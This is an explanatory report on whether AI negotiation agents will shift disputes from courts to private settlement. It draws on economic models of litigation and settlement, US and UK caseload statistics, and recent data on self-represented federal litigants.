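# AI Negotiation Agents and the Move of Disputes from Courts to Private Bargaining

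## How disputes end and why AI might take them out of court

An AI negotiation agent is an AI system that makes and answers offers for a person or company (its principal) within limits the principal has set. It can estimate what a legal claim is worth, write a letter demanding payment, trade offers with the other side at any hour and draft the settlement contract, all for far less than a lawyer would charge. Some economists and technologists expect such cheap bargaining to let people settle conflicts that now need a public authority. This expectation, applied to courts, is a displacement thesis that private outcomes will replace judges' decisions. Most disputes already ended without a judge's decision before these agents existed, which limits how many decisions the agents could replace.

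### One dispute, from complaint to appeal

A tenant moves out of a flat and gets back $600 of a $1,500 deposit. The landlord has kept the other $900 for repainting and a stained carpet. The tenant says the stain was there when she moved in.

She complains by email and the landlord refuses. Many disputes end here because the money does not seem worth the trouble. If she persists, she sends a demand letter stating the sum, the legal ground for it and the date after which she will sue. At this stage the exchange is private, each side pays its own costs, and no one has decided the dispute or is bound by the letter.

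Then the two negotiate. Suppose the tenant would accept $500 or more and the landlord would pay up to $650. The sums between those two figures are the settlement range. Whether a range exists depends on what each side expects from a court and what getting there would cost. If they agree on $580, they have a settlement, a contract that ends the dispute, usually without any finding on who was right about the carpet. The parties decide and pay for themselves, and normally nobody publishes the terms. The next tenant who argues with the same landlord cannot rely on the deal and will probably never hear of it.

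Parties who need help reaching a settlement may use a mediator, a neutral third party who carries offers back and forth, tests each side's account and suggests terms, but cannot impose a result. The parties often share the mediator's fee, though some courts provide mediators free. Any agreement they reach is a private contract, as it would be without a mediator.

In arbitration, the parties agree, often through a clause in a lease or an insurance policy, to accept the ruling of a private decision-maker called an arbitrator, and a court will enforce that ruling. They also pay for the arbitrator. The ruling usually stays confidential, and later arbitrators do not have to follow it.

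In adjudication, a public court decides the dispute by applying the law, and it can bind the landlord whether or not he agreed to take part. The tenant pays a filing fee, and taxpayers cover much of the court's cost. The hearing is normally open and the judgment goes on the public record, but it binds only the tenant and the landlord. If one of them appeals, the appeal court looks mainly at whether the first judge got the law right, and its published decision becomes a precedent, which later courts must follow or give weight to. A ruling that landlords must prove what condition a carpet was in when the lease began would therefore affect every landlord in the jurisdiction. Hardly any deposit disputes get that far, because the legal fees would be several times the $900 at stake.

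Software can do much of the work of resolving disputes. In online dispute resolution (ODR), parties negotiate, mediate or get a decision through software that a company, platform or court runs. An AI arbitrator is an AI system that drafts or makes the decision in an arbitration, with or without a human's approval.

In *Economic Analysis of Legal Disputes and Their Resolution*, Cooter and Rubinfeld (2002) treat a dispute as a sequence of decisions by self-interested parties with limited information, who can end it at various stages. On that view, changing the cost of one stage alters how many disputes reach the next. If AI makes a demand letter cost nothing to write, it can change a court's caseload even if the court doesn't use AI.

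### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

The tenant's $500 and the landlord's $650 both depend on a guess about what a judge would do. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) described this dependence in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, a study of divorce. They argued that the outcome a court would impose gives each spouse "bargaining chips" before talks begin.

They asked the reader to imagine a law that gave every mother custody and every father two weekends a month, along with a fixed division of the money. Because each parent could fall back on those terms, neither would sign an agreement that left him or her worse off than going to court. But they might agree to different terms. A father who wanted more time with the child could pay for it, and a mother who found full custody a burden might accept less money in return for having the child less often.

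Actual rules are vaguer than that. Mnookin and Kornhauser listed five influences on the bargain: the parents' preferences, the bargaining chips the law gives them, uncertainty about the court's decision (together with each side's attitude to risk), the costs of the process and each side's ability to bear them, and strategic behaviour. They offered no formula for combining these, and conceded that no existing theory of bargaining allowed confident predictions. An AI agent most clearly affects uncertainty and cost, because it can forecast a judgment and negotiate cheaply. It may also affect strategy, if one side's agent can bluff or hold out better than the other's.

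Private bargaining was already widespread in divorce by the 1970s. Probably fewer than 10 percent of American divorces were contested in court. In an English study, courts changed the child's residence in only 0.6 percent of uncontested cases, although the law made judges responsible for the child's welfare. In Connecticut, the average hearing for an uncontested divorce lasted four minutes.

*The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, which draws on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, calls the law's effect on negotiation an open question. It hypothesizes that the effect varies with how claimants frame their claims, how lawyers take part, and how claimants use networks for information. A tenant who has never heard of the deposit rules gets little help from them. An AI agent that uses those rules in negotiating could therefore increase the law's influence on private bargaining,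 even as courts apply the law less often.

### Trials were rare before AI

The law professor Marc Galanter (2004) found that the share of US federal civil cases ending in trial fell from 11.5 percent in 1962 to 1.8 percent in 2002, and that the number of trials had dropped by 60 percent since the mid-1980s. His study, *The Vanishing Trial*, gave the decline its name. Galanter (2005) told the US Senate that the decline was odd because the number of lawyers, the money spent on law and the volume of legal material had all grown.

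Galanter and Frozena (2015) report that federal district courts began 3,211 civil trials in 2012, down from 5,802 in 1962, even though they disposed of about five times as many cases in 2012. Civil trials also declined in state courts, which hear most ordinary disputes. In a sample of 45 populous counties, they fell from 22,451 in 1992 to 10,813 in 2005.

Federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 30, 2025, the latest full year available. Of these, 1,681 (0.4 percent) had reached trial, according to the U.S. Courts table *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. In the same series, the share was 4.3 percent in 1990 and 0.5 percent in 2020. Almost all of the decline came before generative AI was in general use, so negotiation agents cannot have caused it.

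Oregon's state courts closed 628,526 cases of all types in 2025. Of these, 1.63 percent ended in a trial before a judge alone and 0.26 percent in a jury trial, according to the Oregon Courts' *State Trial Courts Cases Tried Analysis*. For England and Wales, *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports 454,000 County Court claims in the last three months of 2025, 65,000 defended claims and 13,000 claims that went to trial. The number of trials was higher than a year earlier. Most of these claims evidently meet no defence, and the claimant can then usually get judgment by default, without a hearing or a settlement.

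Judges decide more than the 0.4 percent of cases that reach trial. They can also dismiss a claim at the outset or give summary judgment, a ruling without trial when no important facts are in dispute. Of the federal cases closed in the year to September 2025, 60,674 ended with no court action and 318,461 after some court action but before the pretrial stage. Those categories record how far a case had gone, not whether a judge dismissed it or the parties settled. *The Visible Trial*, a reply to the worry about vanishing trials, describes adjudication as a continuous process in which judges assess a case and disclose information along the way, with trial as more of a guide than a destination. On that account, courts still do a good deal of adjudicating that AI agents could displace.

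### The two things a court produces

*Adjudication as a Private Good* (Landes and Posner, 1978) distinguishes two services that courts provide. Dispute resolution is determining whether somebody broke a rule, and rule formulation is creating legal rules as a by-product of settling disputes. One service can be provided without the other, as when a jury verdict ends a dispute but sets no precedent, or when a legislature makes rules.

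Landes and Posner then asked whether a private market could supply each service. They thought it largely could for dispute resolution. Private judges who compete for business need a reputation for competence and impartiality, because parties will refuse to appear before a judge they distrust. The state might still have to bring in a reluctant defendant and enforce the result.

They were much more doubtful that private judges would produce rules. A private judge who explains a decision with care gives free guidance to strangers and rival judges. Clear rules also prevent disputes, which reduces the judge's income. In their example, suppose the best rule for society makes an aircraft's owner pay for all damage from sonic booms. A private judge who announced that rule would never get another sonic-boom case, because no owner would agree to appear. Judges who depend on both sides' consent will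 tend to prefer vague standards that leave each side a chance of winning.

Landes and Posner allowed for exceptions. Competing judges might publish reasoned opinions as advertising, and those opinions would then serve as precedents. The consent problem also shrinks when parties commit before a dispute arises to a judge who applies known rules, or when a trade association controls the rules for its members. But in their account, commercial arbitrators, the main existing example of private judges, did not produce precedents. Much of the benefit of rule-making goes to people who never sue anyone, and Landes and Posner saw this as a reason to pay judges out of taxes and keep court fees low.

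The carpet settlement ends one dispute but creates no rule. It relies on existing rules without using them up, since the $500 and the $650 both reflect rules that earlier litigants and taxpayers paid to establish. Landes and Posner treat the missing rule as a loss to future parties. Owen Fiss, the best-known critic of settlement, thought more was at stake than guidance for those parties.

### The case for displacement

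The idea that AI will move disputes into private bargaining goes back to the economist Ronald Coase's work on transaction costs, the costs of finding the other party, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. A deal that would benefit both sides does not happen if arranging it costs more than it is worth. The landlord and the tenant will not spend $700 on lawyers to divide $900. When bargaining is that expensive, a regulation or a court order may be the only practical way to deal with the conflict until bargaining becomes cheap enough for people to strike the deal themselves.

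*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which Seb Krier of Google DeepMind's AI policy staff wrote in a personal capacity, takes this reasoning furthest. It imagines a personal agent for everyone. A delivery truck's agent finds a high "clean air fee" on a street where a child has asthma, and either pays it or takes another route. Neighbours' agents settle disputes over noise and parking. Krier suggests that bargaining that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in computing. Automated escrow (money that software holds until both sides perform) and reputation systems would replace legal battles over enforcement with a quick computer check. Krier also wants to automate dispute resolution within government, as part of a wider overhaul of public institutions.

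Krier would still keep the courts. If the truck's owner agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, there must be "a neutral arbiter with the power to enforce the agreement". The state would go on defining property rights, contract law, criminal justice and constitutional rights. It would also decide who starts with which right, for example whether residents may demand clean air or drivers may pollute until somebody pays them to stop. Krier would start from the rights that "centuries of jurisprudence" have set up and leave changes to democratic politics. That starting point consists largely of rules that Landes and Posner described as a by-product of litigation, so the proposal relies on rules that courts would renew more slowly if they decided fewer cases. Legislatures could make new rules instead, if they acted, and Krier thinks agents would help them.

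Most lawsuits also differ from the essay's examples because they are about the past. The parties in the truck and street example are bargaining over a future trade-off with a known price, while the landlord and the tenant disagree about what already happened. Even when bargaining is inexpensive, two parties who are each confident they are right can talk for a long time and still disagree about a stain.

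*The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, is an economics paper about markets that barely discusses courts. It argues that AI agents can learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at low marginal cost. Because agents cost little to run, they can open negotiations earlier, run many at once and keep each going longer. They could also give an ordinary user the bargaining power of somebody who transacts constantly. That would matter in disputes between a repeat player, such as an insurer with thousands of similar claims, and a one-shot player with a single claim.

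Shahidi and colleagues are more cautious than Krier about the result. They call the net effect on welfare an empirical question and warn of congestion. When AI makes it nearly free to write a tailored job application, employers receive too many applications and find it harder to pick the right candidate. They leave open whether the user or the developer should be liable for harm an agent does, and look to regulation and product-liability law to settle it. The congestion argument readily applies to courts, since a tool that can cheaply write a demand letter can also cheaply write a lawsuit. Self-represented litigants, who conduct a case without a lawyer, have been filing more lawsuits.

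The argument also appears in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. In it, Obadia (2026) writes that AI "is collapsing" Coasean transaction costs and foresees agents that negotiate and verify on people's behalf. This is hardly independent support, since Krier's essay thanks Obadia for comments. Krier, like Shahidi and colleagues, describes a mechanism that could work in more than one direction but offers no data on legal disputes.

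### Three meanings of displacement

"Fewer disputes go to court" can mean that people file fewer lawsuits, that judges decide a smaller share of the lawsuits filed, or that more disputes end before anyone files. To see how far these can differ, suppose a city has 1,000 disputes a year over rental deposits, and then tenants and landlords get AI agents.

| How the dispute ends | Before agents | With agents |
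|---|---:|---:|
| Tenant gives up | 700 | 300 |
| Private settlement, no lawsuit | 200 | 550 |
| Lawsuit, then settled or dropped | 90 | 141 |
| Lawsuit, decided by a judge | 10 | 9 |

Filings rise from 100 to 150, but the share that a judge decides falls from 10 to 6 percent, so judges decide nine cases instead of ten. The lower share suggests displacement, while the rise in filings suggests the opposite. Disputes that never reach court fall from 900 to 850, even though private settlements without a lawsuit nearly triple. Most of the new settlements are with tenants who would otherwise have stayed silent. With other numbers, the agents could instead leave the court with no cases. A count of private settlements cannot by itself establish displacement, because it leaves out what the parties would otherwise have done.

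Federal filings are already rising, while trials remain rare. The U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Commenced, Terminated, and Pending* shows new civil cases increasing from 290,896 in the year to September 2024 to 303,563 in the year to September 2025. In that second year, 0.4 percent of closed cases reached trial. The U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* reports 359,059 filings for the year to June 2026.

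A change in the number of court cases need not be due to AI. TRAC, a research organisation that compiles US government records, counted 41,887 federal immigration suits in a single year, most of them challenges to actions of the federal government. In TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026*, the government was the defendant in 36.9 percent of the month's new civil cases. A change in immigration enforcement can therefore hide any effect of negotiation agents on total filings, so researchers need to test for that effect in particular kinds of case, such as debt, deposits or insurance. Disputes that never reach court are even harder to track because court statistics cover only filed cases. Researchers have to look for them in surveys and in the records of insurers, landlords and platforms.

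## When parties settle and when they sue

A simple economic model explains limits like the tenant's $500 and the landlord's $650 in the carpet dispute. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, credits the basic model to Friedman, Landes and Gould, who proposed it between 1969 and 1973. AI can change several terms of the model at once, so its effect on settlement depends on which terms it changes most.

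### The settlement condition

Suppose a claimant and a defendant are negotiating before a trial. Six quantities describe their position:

- J is the judgment, the sum the court will award if the claimant wins.
- pP is the claimant's estimate of her chance of winning (P stands for plaintiff, the American word for a claimant).
- pD is the defendant's estimate of the same thing, the chance that the claimant wins.
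- cP is what a trial would cost the claimant.
- cD is what a trial would cost the defendant.
- b is what the two of them together spend on bargaining.

The claimant expects a trial to bring in pP·J and to cost her cP, so she should accept no less than pP·J − cP. The defendant expects to lose pD·J and to spend cD, so he should pay no more than pD·J + cD. These sums are the two ends of the settlement range. Bargaining uses up b of whatever they save by staying out of court. A deal that leaves both better off is therefore possible when

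(pP − pD)·J + b ≤ cP + cD

Both parties can gain from settling when the money a settlement saves is greater than the gap between their estimates of the claim's value plus the cost of negotiating.

Suppose a claim has J = $100,000. The claimant thinks she has a 70 percent chance of winning (pP = 0.7), and the defendant thinks she has a 40 percent chance (pD = 0.4). A trial would cost each of them $20,000, and bargaining is free (b = 0). She will accept $70,000 − $20,000 = $50,000 or more, and he will pay up to $40,000 + $20,000 = $60,000. Both would therefore prefer any settlement between $50,000 and $60,000 to a trial.

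If AI halves both parties' trial costs, her minimum rises to $60,000, because a trial would leave her with more, and his maximum falls to $50,000, because a trial would cost him less. No settlement amount is then acceptable to both, although neither has changed their mind about the case and a trial would still waste $20,000.

Suppose they then consult a forecast that both trust, and it moves her belief to 0.6 and his to 0.5. With trial costs still at $10,000 each, she will accept as little as $50,000 and he will pay up to $60,000, which restores the original settlement range. A wrong forecast that both sides believe will also produce a settlement, but for the wrong amount.

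Bargaining costs matter in the same way. With the original beliefs and trial costs, the two parties would gain $10,000 from a deal, before bargaining costs. If lawyers' hours and a mediator's fee bring b to $12,000, the left-hand side of the condition is $42,000 and the right-hand side is $40,000, so they go to trial. If AI agents can do the bargaining for $1,000, the left-hand side falls to $31,000 and a deal is possible again.

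Shavell infers from the condition that a trial becomes more likely when a claimant is more confident of winning than the defendant thinks she should be. If the defendant shares her confidence, he will simply pay more to settle. Shavell also infers that higher stakes magnify disagreement. If the two sides' estimates of her chance of winning differ by ten percentage points, that gap is worth $1,000 on a $10,000 claim and $100,000 on a $1,000,000 claim. Legal costs tend to rise with the stakes too, however, which favors settlement. All of this assumes that the parties care only about average outcomes. Someone who dislikes risk will give up extra money to avoid a trial, which widens the range of settlements both sides would accept.

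The example also assumes the American rule, under which each side pays its own trial costs whoever wins. Shavell (1981) compared ways of allocating those costs in *Suit and Settlement Vs. Trial*. Under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' costs. With the original figures, the claimant expects $70,000 from the judgment but sees a 30 percent chance of paying $40,000 in costs, so her minimum is $58,000. The defendant sees a 40 percent chance of paying $140,000 in judgment and costs, so his maximum is $56,000. There is no settlement range because each side is optimistic enough to expect the other to pay the costs.

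Even when the condition holds, talks may never begin, because the condition treats b as a joint cost that the two sides can divide as they like. *Costly Pretrial Agreements* (Anderlini, Felli and Immordino, 2019) looks at costs that each side has to pay before talks start, such as studying the file and clearing a day to meet. In its example, a claim is worth 100 on average at trial, a trial costs each side 20, and preparing to negotiate costs each side 10. If the two have equal bargaining power, they settle for 100, and the claimant keeps 90, compared with 80 from a trial. But if she has only a tenth of the bargaining power, the settlement is 84, and she would keep only 74 after preparation costs. She therefore skips the talks, and together they spend 40 on a trial they could have avoided by spending 20 on preparation. If an AI agent prepared her case for 1, she would keep 83 and choose to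 negotiate, even if the agent made her no better at bargaining.

### When a threat to sue is worth answering

The analysis so far assumes that the claimant will go to trial if talks fail. A defendant has little reason to pay a claimant who he knows will give up. A $2,000 claim with a 60 percent chance of success is worth $1,200 on average. If suing costs $3,000, the claimant would expect to lose $1,800 by going to trial, and a defendant who can work this out will ignore her demand. The settlement condition alone doesn't capture this problem. It is easily met if both sides agree on the 60 percent, but the claimant's minimum is below zero, so the defendant can offer nothing.

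If AI lowers the cost of suing to $300, she gains $900 on average by going ahead, so her threat to sue is now credible. If the defendant also puts her chance of winning at 60 percent and would spend $300 on his defence, he will pay up to $1,500, and the two can settle anywhere between $900 and $1,500. Cheaper litigation has created a new suit, or at least a credible threat of one, and a new settlement.

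People may abandon many claims because suing would cost more than they could recover. Shavell estimated that starting a lawsuit could take 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $250 an hour, or $5,000, so even someone certain to win would not sue over a smaller loss. Those rates date from around 2001, and small claims courts lower the threshold. But every reduction in the cost of suing leads people to bring some claims they would previously have abandoned.

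The extra suits may be worthwhile. In one of Shavell's examples, a $10 precaution would cut the chance of a $1,000 accident from 10 percent to 1 percent. Suing costs each victim $3,000, so nobody sues and nobody takes the precaution. Society would be better off if victims did sue, even counting both sides' legal costs, because there would be a tenth as many accidents. In another of his examples, no precaution can prevent the accidents, so lawsuits only add legal costs. In both cases, claimants decide whether to sue without considering deterrence or what the defendant and the court have to spend.

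Some claimants who would never go to trial still get paid. *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (Bebchuk, 1987) attributes this to the defendant's lack of information. He may not know how badly the claimant was hurt or how much she would spend on a trial, so he cannot tell a bluff from a serious claim. He makes one offer that balances the risk of paying a bluffer against the risk of a trial. The more bluffers he expects, the lower his offer, and the more often claimants with good cases reject it and go to trial. When AI makes demand letters nearly free to send, a letter is weaker evidence that the sender would go to trial, and people with sound claims may find it harder to settle.

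### Who would buy a forecast of the trial

Both sides saw the forecast that made the $100,000 deal possible, and neither had to pay for it. In *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, Gans (2024) asks who would pay for such a forecast. In his basic model, the two sides agree on the claimant's chance of winning. One company sells a perfect prediction of the verdict, the buyer can prove to the other side what the prediction is, and each side knows whether the other has bought it. The parties split the savings from a settlement equally.

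Suppose the judgment J would be $100,000, both sides think the claimant has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a trial would cost the claimant $10,000 and the defendant $30,000. The claimant would accept as little as $40,000 and the defendant would pay up to $80,000, so without a forecast they settle halfway, at $60,000. The defendant pays more than the claim's average value of $50,000 because a trial would cost him more than it would cost her.

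Now suppose the defendant buys the forecast. If it predicts that the claimant will lose, he shows it to her and she drops the case. If it predicts that she will win, he would rather keep it to himself. But she knows that he bought it and would have shown it to her if it favored him, so she infers from his silence that she will win, and they settle for $110,000. Similarly, a claimant who buys a forecast and withholds it reveals that it predicts she will lose. One purchase therefore informs both sides, whether or not the buyer discloses the forecast.

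With the forecast, the defendant pays $55,000 on average instead of $60,000, so he would pay up to $5,000 for it. The claimant would lose $5,000 on average and would not buy it at any price. Gans shows that, in general, when the two sides share the same beliefs, only the side with the higher trial costs wants the forecast, because those costs then weaken its bargaining position only when the claim is good.

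Even so, neither party buys the forecast. They were going to settle anyway, so it would not spare them a trial, and together they would be worse off by its price. If it costs $2,000, they can settle for $56,000 before anyone buys it. The defendant then pays less than the $57,000 he would expect to spend if he bought the forecast, and the claimant gets more than the $55,000 she would expect in that case. The option to buy a forecast has still moved the settlement by $4,000. Gans infers that a company would struggle to sell predictions case by case and would do better with subscriptions, which is how legal technology firms already charge.

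The result changes when the parties hold different beliefs. Suppose again that the claimant puts the chance of winning the case at 0.7 and the defendant puts it at 0.4, and that a trial would cost the claimant $1,000 and the defendant $25,000. Without a forecast they go to court, because the $30,000 gap between their expected awards exceeds the $26,000 total cost of a trial. The defendant then expects to lose $65,000, including his trial costs. With a forecast, either the claimant drops the case or they settle for $112,000. The defendant thinks a settlement has a 40 percent chance, so he expects to pay $44,800 and would pay up to $20,200 for the forecast. By the same reasoning, the claimant would pay up to $9,400. At any price between those two figures, only the defendant buys the forecast, and the dispute ends without a trial.

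This time the parties cannot save the fee by settling before the forecast, because each thinks it will prove the other wrong. The claimant is 70 percent sure that it will favour her, so she expects $78,400 if she waits. The defendant expects to pay only $44,800 plus the fee, so no early settlement satisfies both of them.

Gans's result requires the two sides' trial costs to be far apart. When the costs are equal, each side hopes the other will pay for the forecast, and he leaves that case open. He also compares forecast prices under the American and English rules, but his settlement condition for the English rule has a sign error, so that comparison needs redoing. His largest simplification is to assume a perfect forecast. Real systems predict a probability from the facts people give them, and a tenant and a landlord may describe the same carpet differently. Gans also assumes neither side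 has private information.

Good field evidence shows that forecasts can work outside such a model. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, gave parties in live cases at Mexico's largest labor court a personalised prediction of the outcome. Settlement rates doubled (nearly doubled, in the later journal version) and cases ended sooner, but only when the worker was there to receive the prediction. Sadka and colleagues link this condition to conflicts of interest between workers and their private lawyers. To have a similar effect, an AI agent might have to show its principal the forecast as well as use it in bargaining. In a separate test, giving workers information before they had contacted a lawyer increased settlements before any suit. The parties received the information free, so the question of who pays never arose. A court could avoid that question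 in the same way by handing out predictions itself.

### The contracting effect and the litigation effect

A forecast narrows disagreement. In *AI and the law*, Thompson (2024) studies what happens when AI makes lawyers cheaper without changing how much the parties disagree. He separates a contracting effect from a litigation effect. The contracting effect arises before any dispute, because AI lets lawyers write fuller contracts for the same price. The buyer and seller of a used van, for example, can agree in advance on who pays if the battery dies within a month, which leaves them less to fight about. The litigation effect is the fall in the price of trial lawyers. It narrows the settlement range, as halving the trial costs did in the earlier example. It also weakens the case for a careful contract, because arguing about the battery later costs less.

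Thompson (2026), in *Hyperlaw*, cannot tell whether disputes between parties with contracts will become more or less common. The answer depends on whether AI reduces the cost of filling gaps in a contract or the cost of disputing by a larger percentage. His earlier paper suggests that contracts could become more complete in commercial property development and large infrastructure projects, where almost any gap is expensive, and less complete in commodity trading and mass consumer goods. Tort law covers accidents and other harms between people who usually have no contract, so AI lowers only the cost of disputing. He expects more trials and faster legal change there, although torts made up only 2 percent of incoming state court cases in his 2019 figures.

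He is firmer about what happens once a dispute exists. Cheaper trials raise the least the claimant will accept and lower the most the defendant will pay, so a smaller share of disputes should settle. He finds that this also holds under the English rule, but the settlement range narrows less there if both sides are optimistic, because each expects the other to pay the legal costs.

That prediction depends on Thompson's assumption that settling costs nothing. He defends it by pointing out that settlement contracts are already simple and that negotiating one costs far less than a trial. Zero may be close enough for a $100,000 claim with $40,000 of trial costs ahead. It is much less convincing for a $900 deposit, where a few hours of letters and calls can cost more than the parties stand to save. The assumption matters a great deal for AI negotiation agents, because the model therefore leaves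 out the saving that Krier and others expect from them.

Including the cost of bargaining, b, can reverse the result. Suppose AI cuts b from $12,000 to $1,000 in the $100,000 case, while each side's trial costs fall from $20,000 to $17,500. Before the change, the $30,000 disagreement plus b came to $42,000, which exceeded the combined trial costs of $40,000, so there was no deal. Afterwards the total is $31,000, which is less than the combined trial costs of $35,000, so there is a deal. In general, settlement becomes easier when the fall in b plus any narrowing of the disagreement exceeds the fall in combined trial costs.

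Still, b cannot fall below zero. Once bargaining is nearly free, any further reduction in trial costs pushes disputes towards court unless beliefs also converge. If trials cost almost nothing, even a small disagreement would be worth taking to a judge. That favours Thompson's prediction in the long run, provided AI makes the whole of a trial cheap. Some costs would remain. Bebchuk's list for claimants includes their own time, delay and psychic costs, and writing a brief in ten minutes does not shorten the wait for a hearing. Thompson adds that overloaded courts might raise filing fees or tighten the rules on who may sue, which would undo part of the saving.

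His evidence does not show how much each cost will fall. He cites experiments in which AI sped up legal tasks by 12 to 32 percent, and a later one in which it raised law students' productivity by up to 130 percent. Faster legal writing could lower the cost of a settlement letter as easily as that of a trial brief.

### Why cheap agents can still fail to agree

In the examples so far, each side could work out the other's limit. Usually, though, each side knows something the other does not, so sensible parties can fail to reach a deal even if bargaining is free. *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk 1984) showed how one-sided knowledge leads to trial. Suppose only the defendant knows how careful he was. The claimant knows the mix of careful and careless defendants in cases like hers but cannot tell which kind she is facing.

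Shavell gives a version with numbers. The judgment would be $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. Ten percent of defendants are certain to lose, 60 percent have an even chance and 30 percent would lose only one time in five. To avoid a trial, these groups would pay up to $110,000, $60,000 and $30,000. The claimant can make one demand:

| Demand | Defendants who accept | Claimant's average return |
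|---:|---:|---:|
| $30,000 | 100% | $30,000 |
| $60,000 | 70% | $45,000 |
| $110,000 | 10% | $38,000 |

The plaintiff does best by demanding $60,000, even though she knows that the 30 percent of defendants with the strongest defences will refuse and go to trial. Each of those trials wastes $20,000. A lower demand would prevent them, but the other 70 percent would then pay less.

An agent that bargains at no cost does not change the plaintiff's calculation, but cheaper trials make settlement less likely. If a trial cost each side $2,000 instead of $10,000, a demand of $52,000 would bring her $41,800 on average and a demand of $102,000 would bring $44,400. She would therefore make the higher demand, and the share of cases going to trial would rise from 30 to 90 percent. The jump is unusually sharp because the example has only three types of defendant, but it fits the basic model, in which a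 plaintiff who saves less by settling has less reason to moderate her demand.

More rounds of offers may help each side learn about the other, but Shavell notes that private information can still lead to trial in models with several rounds. *Settlement and Trial* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2014) describes a model by Reinganum and Wilde in which only the claimant knows how much harm she suffered. If the defendant believed every figure, claimants with small losses would ask for large sums. To discourage this, he has to reject high demands more often than low ones, so some claimants with large, genuine losses end up in court even if their agents report those losses honestly.

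Verifiable evidence promotes settlement more than unsupported claims do. Daughety and Reinganum also report a model by Sobel in which the defendant must hand over his private information if the claimant rejects his first offer. This duty always makes a trial less likely. It also helps the claimant at the defendant's expense, so defendants have a reason to resist it. If both sides had to reveal everything before they bargained, they would always settle. Software that lets each side easily check the other's documents could therefore lead to more settlements than software that trades offers faster.

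Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a more general limit. They studied one seller and one buyer bargaining over a single object. In a lawsuit the claimant is in effect the seller, because she gives up her right to sue in return for money. The theorem has several conditions:

- Each side knows its own value for the object and has only a probability distribution for the other's.
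- The two values are independent, so neither side can learn anything about the other's value from its own.
- Each value can fall anywhere within some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both sides are risk-neutral.
- Neither side takes part if it expects to lose by doing so.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a deal every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The proof covers any set of rules and any number of rounds, so it applies to software as well as people. Each side can gain by misstating its value. To make honesty worthwhile for both, a procedure would have to give them more, on average, than the trade creates.

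Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100,000. The best possible procedure produces a deal only when the buyer's value is at least $25,000 above the seller's, so 7 out of 16 worthwhile deals fail. The failed deals are those with the smallest gains, so the parties still capture about 84 percent of the total benefit. An outsider would have to contribute about $16,700 per negotiation to make every worthwhile deal happen.

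Some disputes do not meet these conditions. Suppose everyone knows that the claimant's minimum is between $40,000 and $50,000 and the defendant's maximum is between $55,000 and $65,000. The intervals do not overlap, so a fixed price of $52,000 works every time without either side revealing its limit. If trial costs then fall by $10,000 on each side, the intervals become $50,000 to $60,000 and $45,000 to $55,000. Because these overlap, a fixed price is no longer certain to work. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which each side's value can be only one of two numbers, and a single posted price again achieves every worthwhile deal.

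Independence is the condition that fits lawsuits least well, because both sides are guessing at the same judgment. *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Friedman and Wittman, 2003) models that situation. Each side receives a noisy signal of what the court would award, and both make offers simultaneously. If the defendant offers at least as much as the claimant demands, they settle at the average of the two figures. Otherwise they go to trial. The 1983 theorem applies more naturally to private facts largely unrelated to the merits, such as how badly the claimant needs money or how much a trial would disrupt the defendant's business. A forecast of the verdict would not reveal these facts, and an agent that protects its principal's interests has good reason to hide them.

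Several of these channels can operate on the same dispute at once:

| What changes | Disputes and lawsuits | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Trials become cheaper for claims already worth suing over | More go on to trial | Less likely, because the range narrows |
| Suing becomes cheap enough to make small claims credible | More suits and threats | More settlements, on claims that used to bring nothing |
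| Bargaining becomes cheaper | Fewer trials, and fewer suits if talks come first | More likely |
| Both sides come to trust the same forecast | Fewer trials, and fewer suits if it comes early | More likely |
| Contracts become more complete | Fewer disputes | No direct effect |
| Cheaper litigation makes careful contracts less worthwhile | More disputes | No direct effect |
| More claimants bluff | More threats | Less likely for good claims, because offers fall |
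| Agents trade offers faster but private facts stay private | Some avoidable trials remain | No guarantee of agreement |
| Each side can cheaply verify the other's private facts | Fewer trials | More likely |

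## Lawsuits and settlements since generative AI

On the settlement model alone, AI could either increase or reduce the number of lawsuits. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2025) expected an increase. Americans leave about 120 million legal problems a year unresolved, and many never become claims because the person does not see a legal wrong. Workers whose employer underpays them may say that they got "stiffed" and take no further action. A chatbot can tell them that they have a wage claim, whom to bring it against, and how. With so many unresolved problems, Arbel thought that even a doubling of civil lawsuits was plausible.

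Arbel prepared a version of the essay for a judges' forum in 2024, before there was much data. He feared that overloaded courts would protect themselves with higher fees and stricter procedure, which would mean "the shrinking of substantive rights".

### More people sue without a lawyer

An effect of AI should appear first among self-represented litigants, because most people other than lawyers could not previously write a passable complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For nearly two decades, about 11 percent of cases had a self-represented party. The share was 11.4 percent in the year to September 2023, then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. In a second federal database, the 2025 share was 19.9 percent,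 but the earlier baseline was also higher, at roughly 14 percent.

Self-represented federal civil cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025, while cases brought with lawyers held steady. Total civil filings in 2025 were 14.4 percent above their earlier average, and self-represented cases accounted for 59 percent of the increase. Arbel's boom has therefore appeared in one part of the federal caseload, but total filings are far from double their earlier average.

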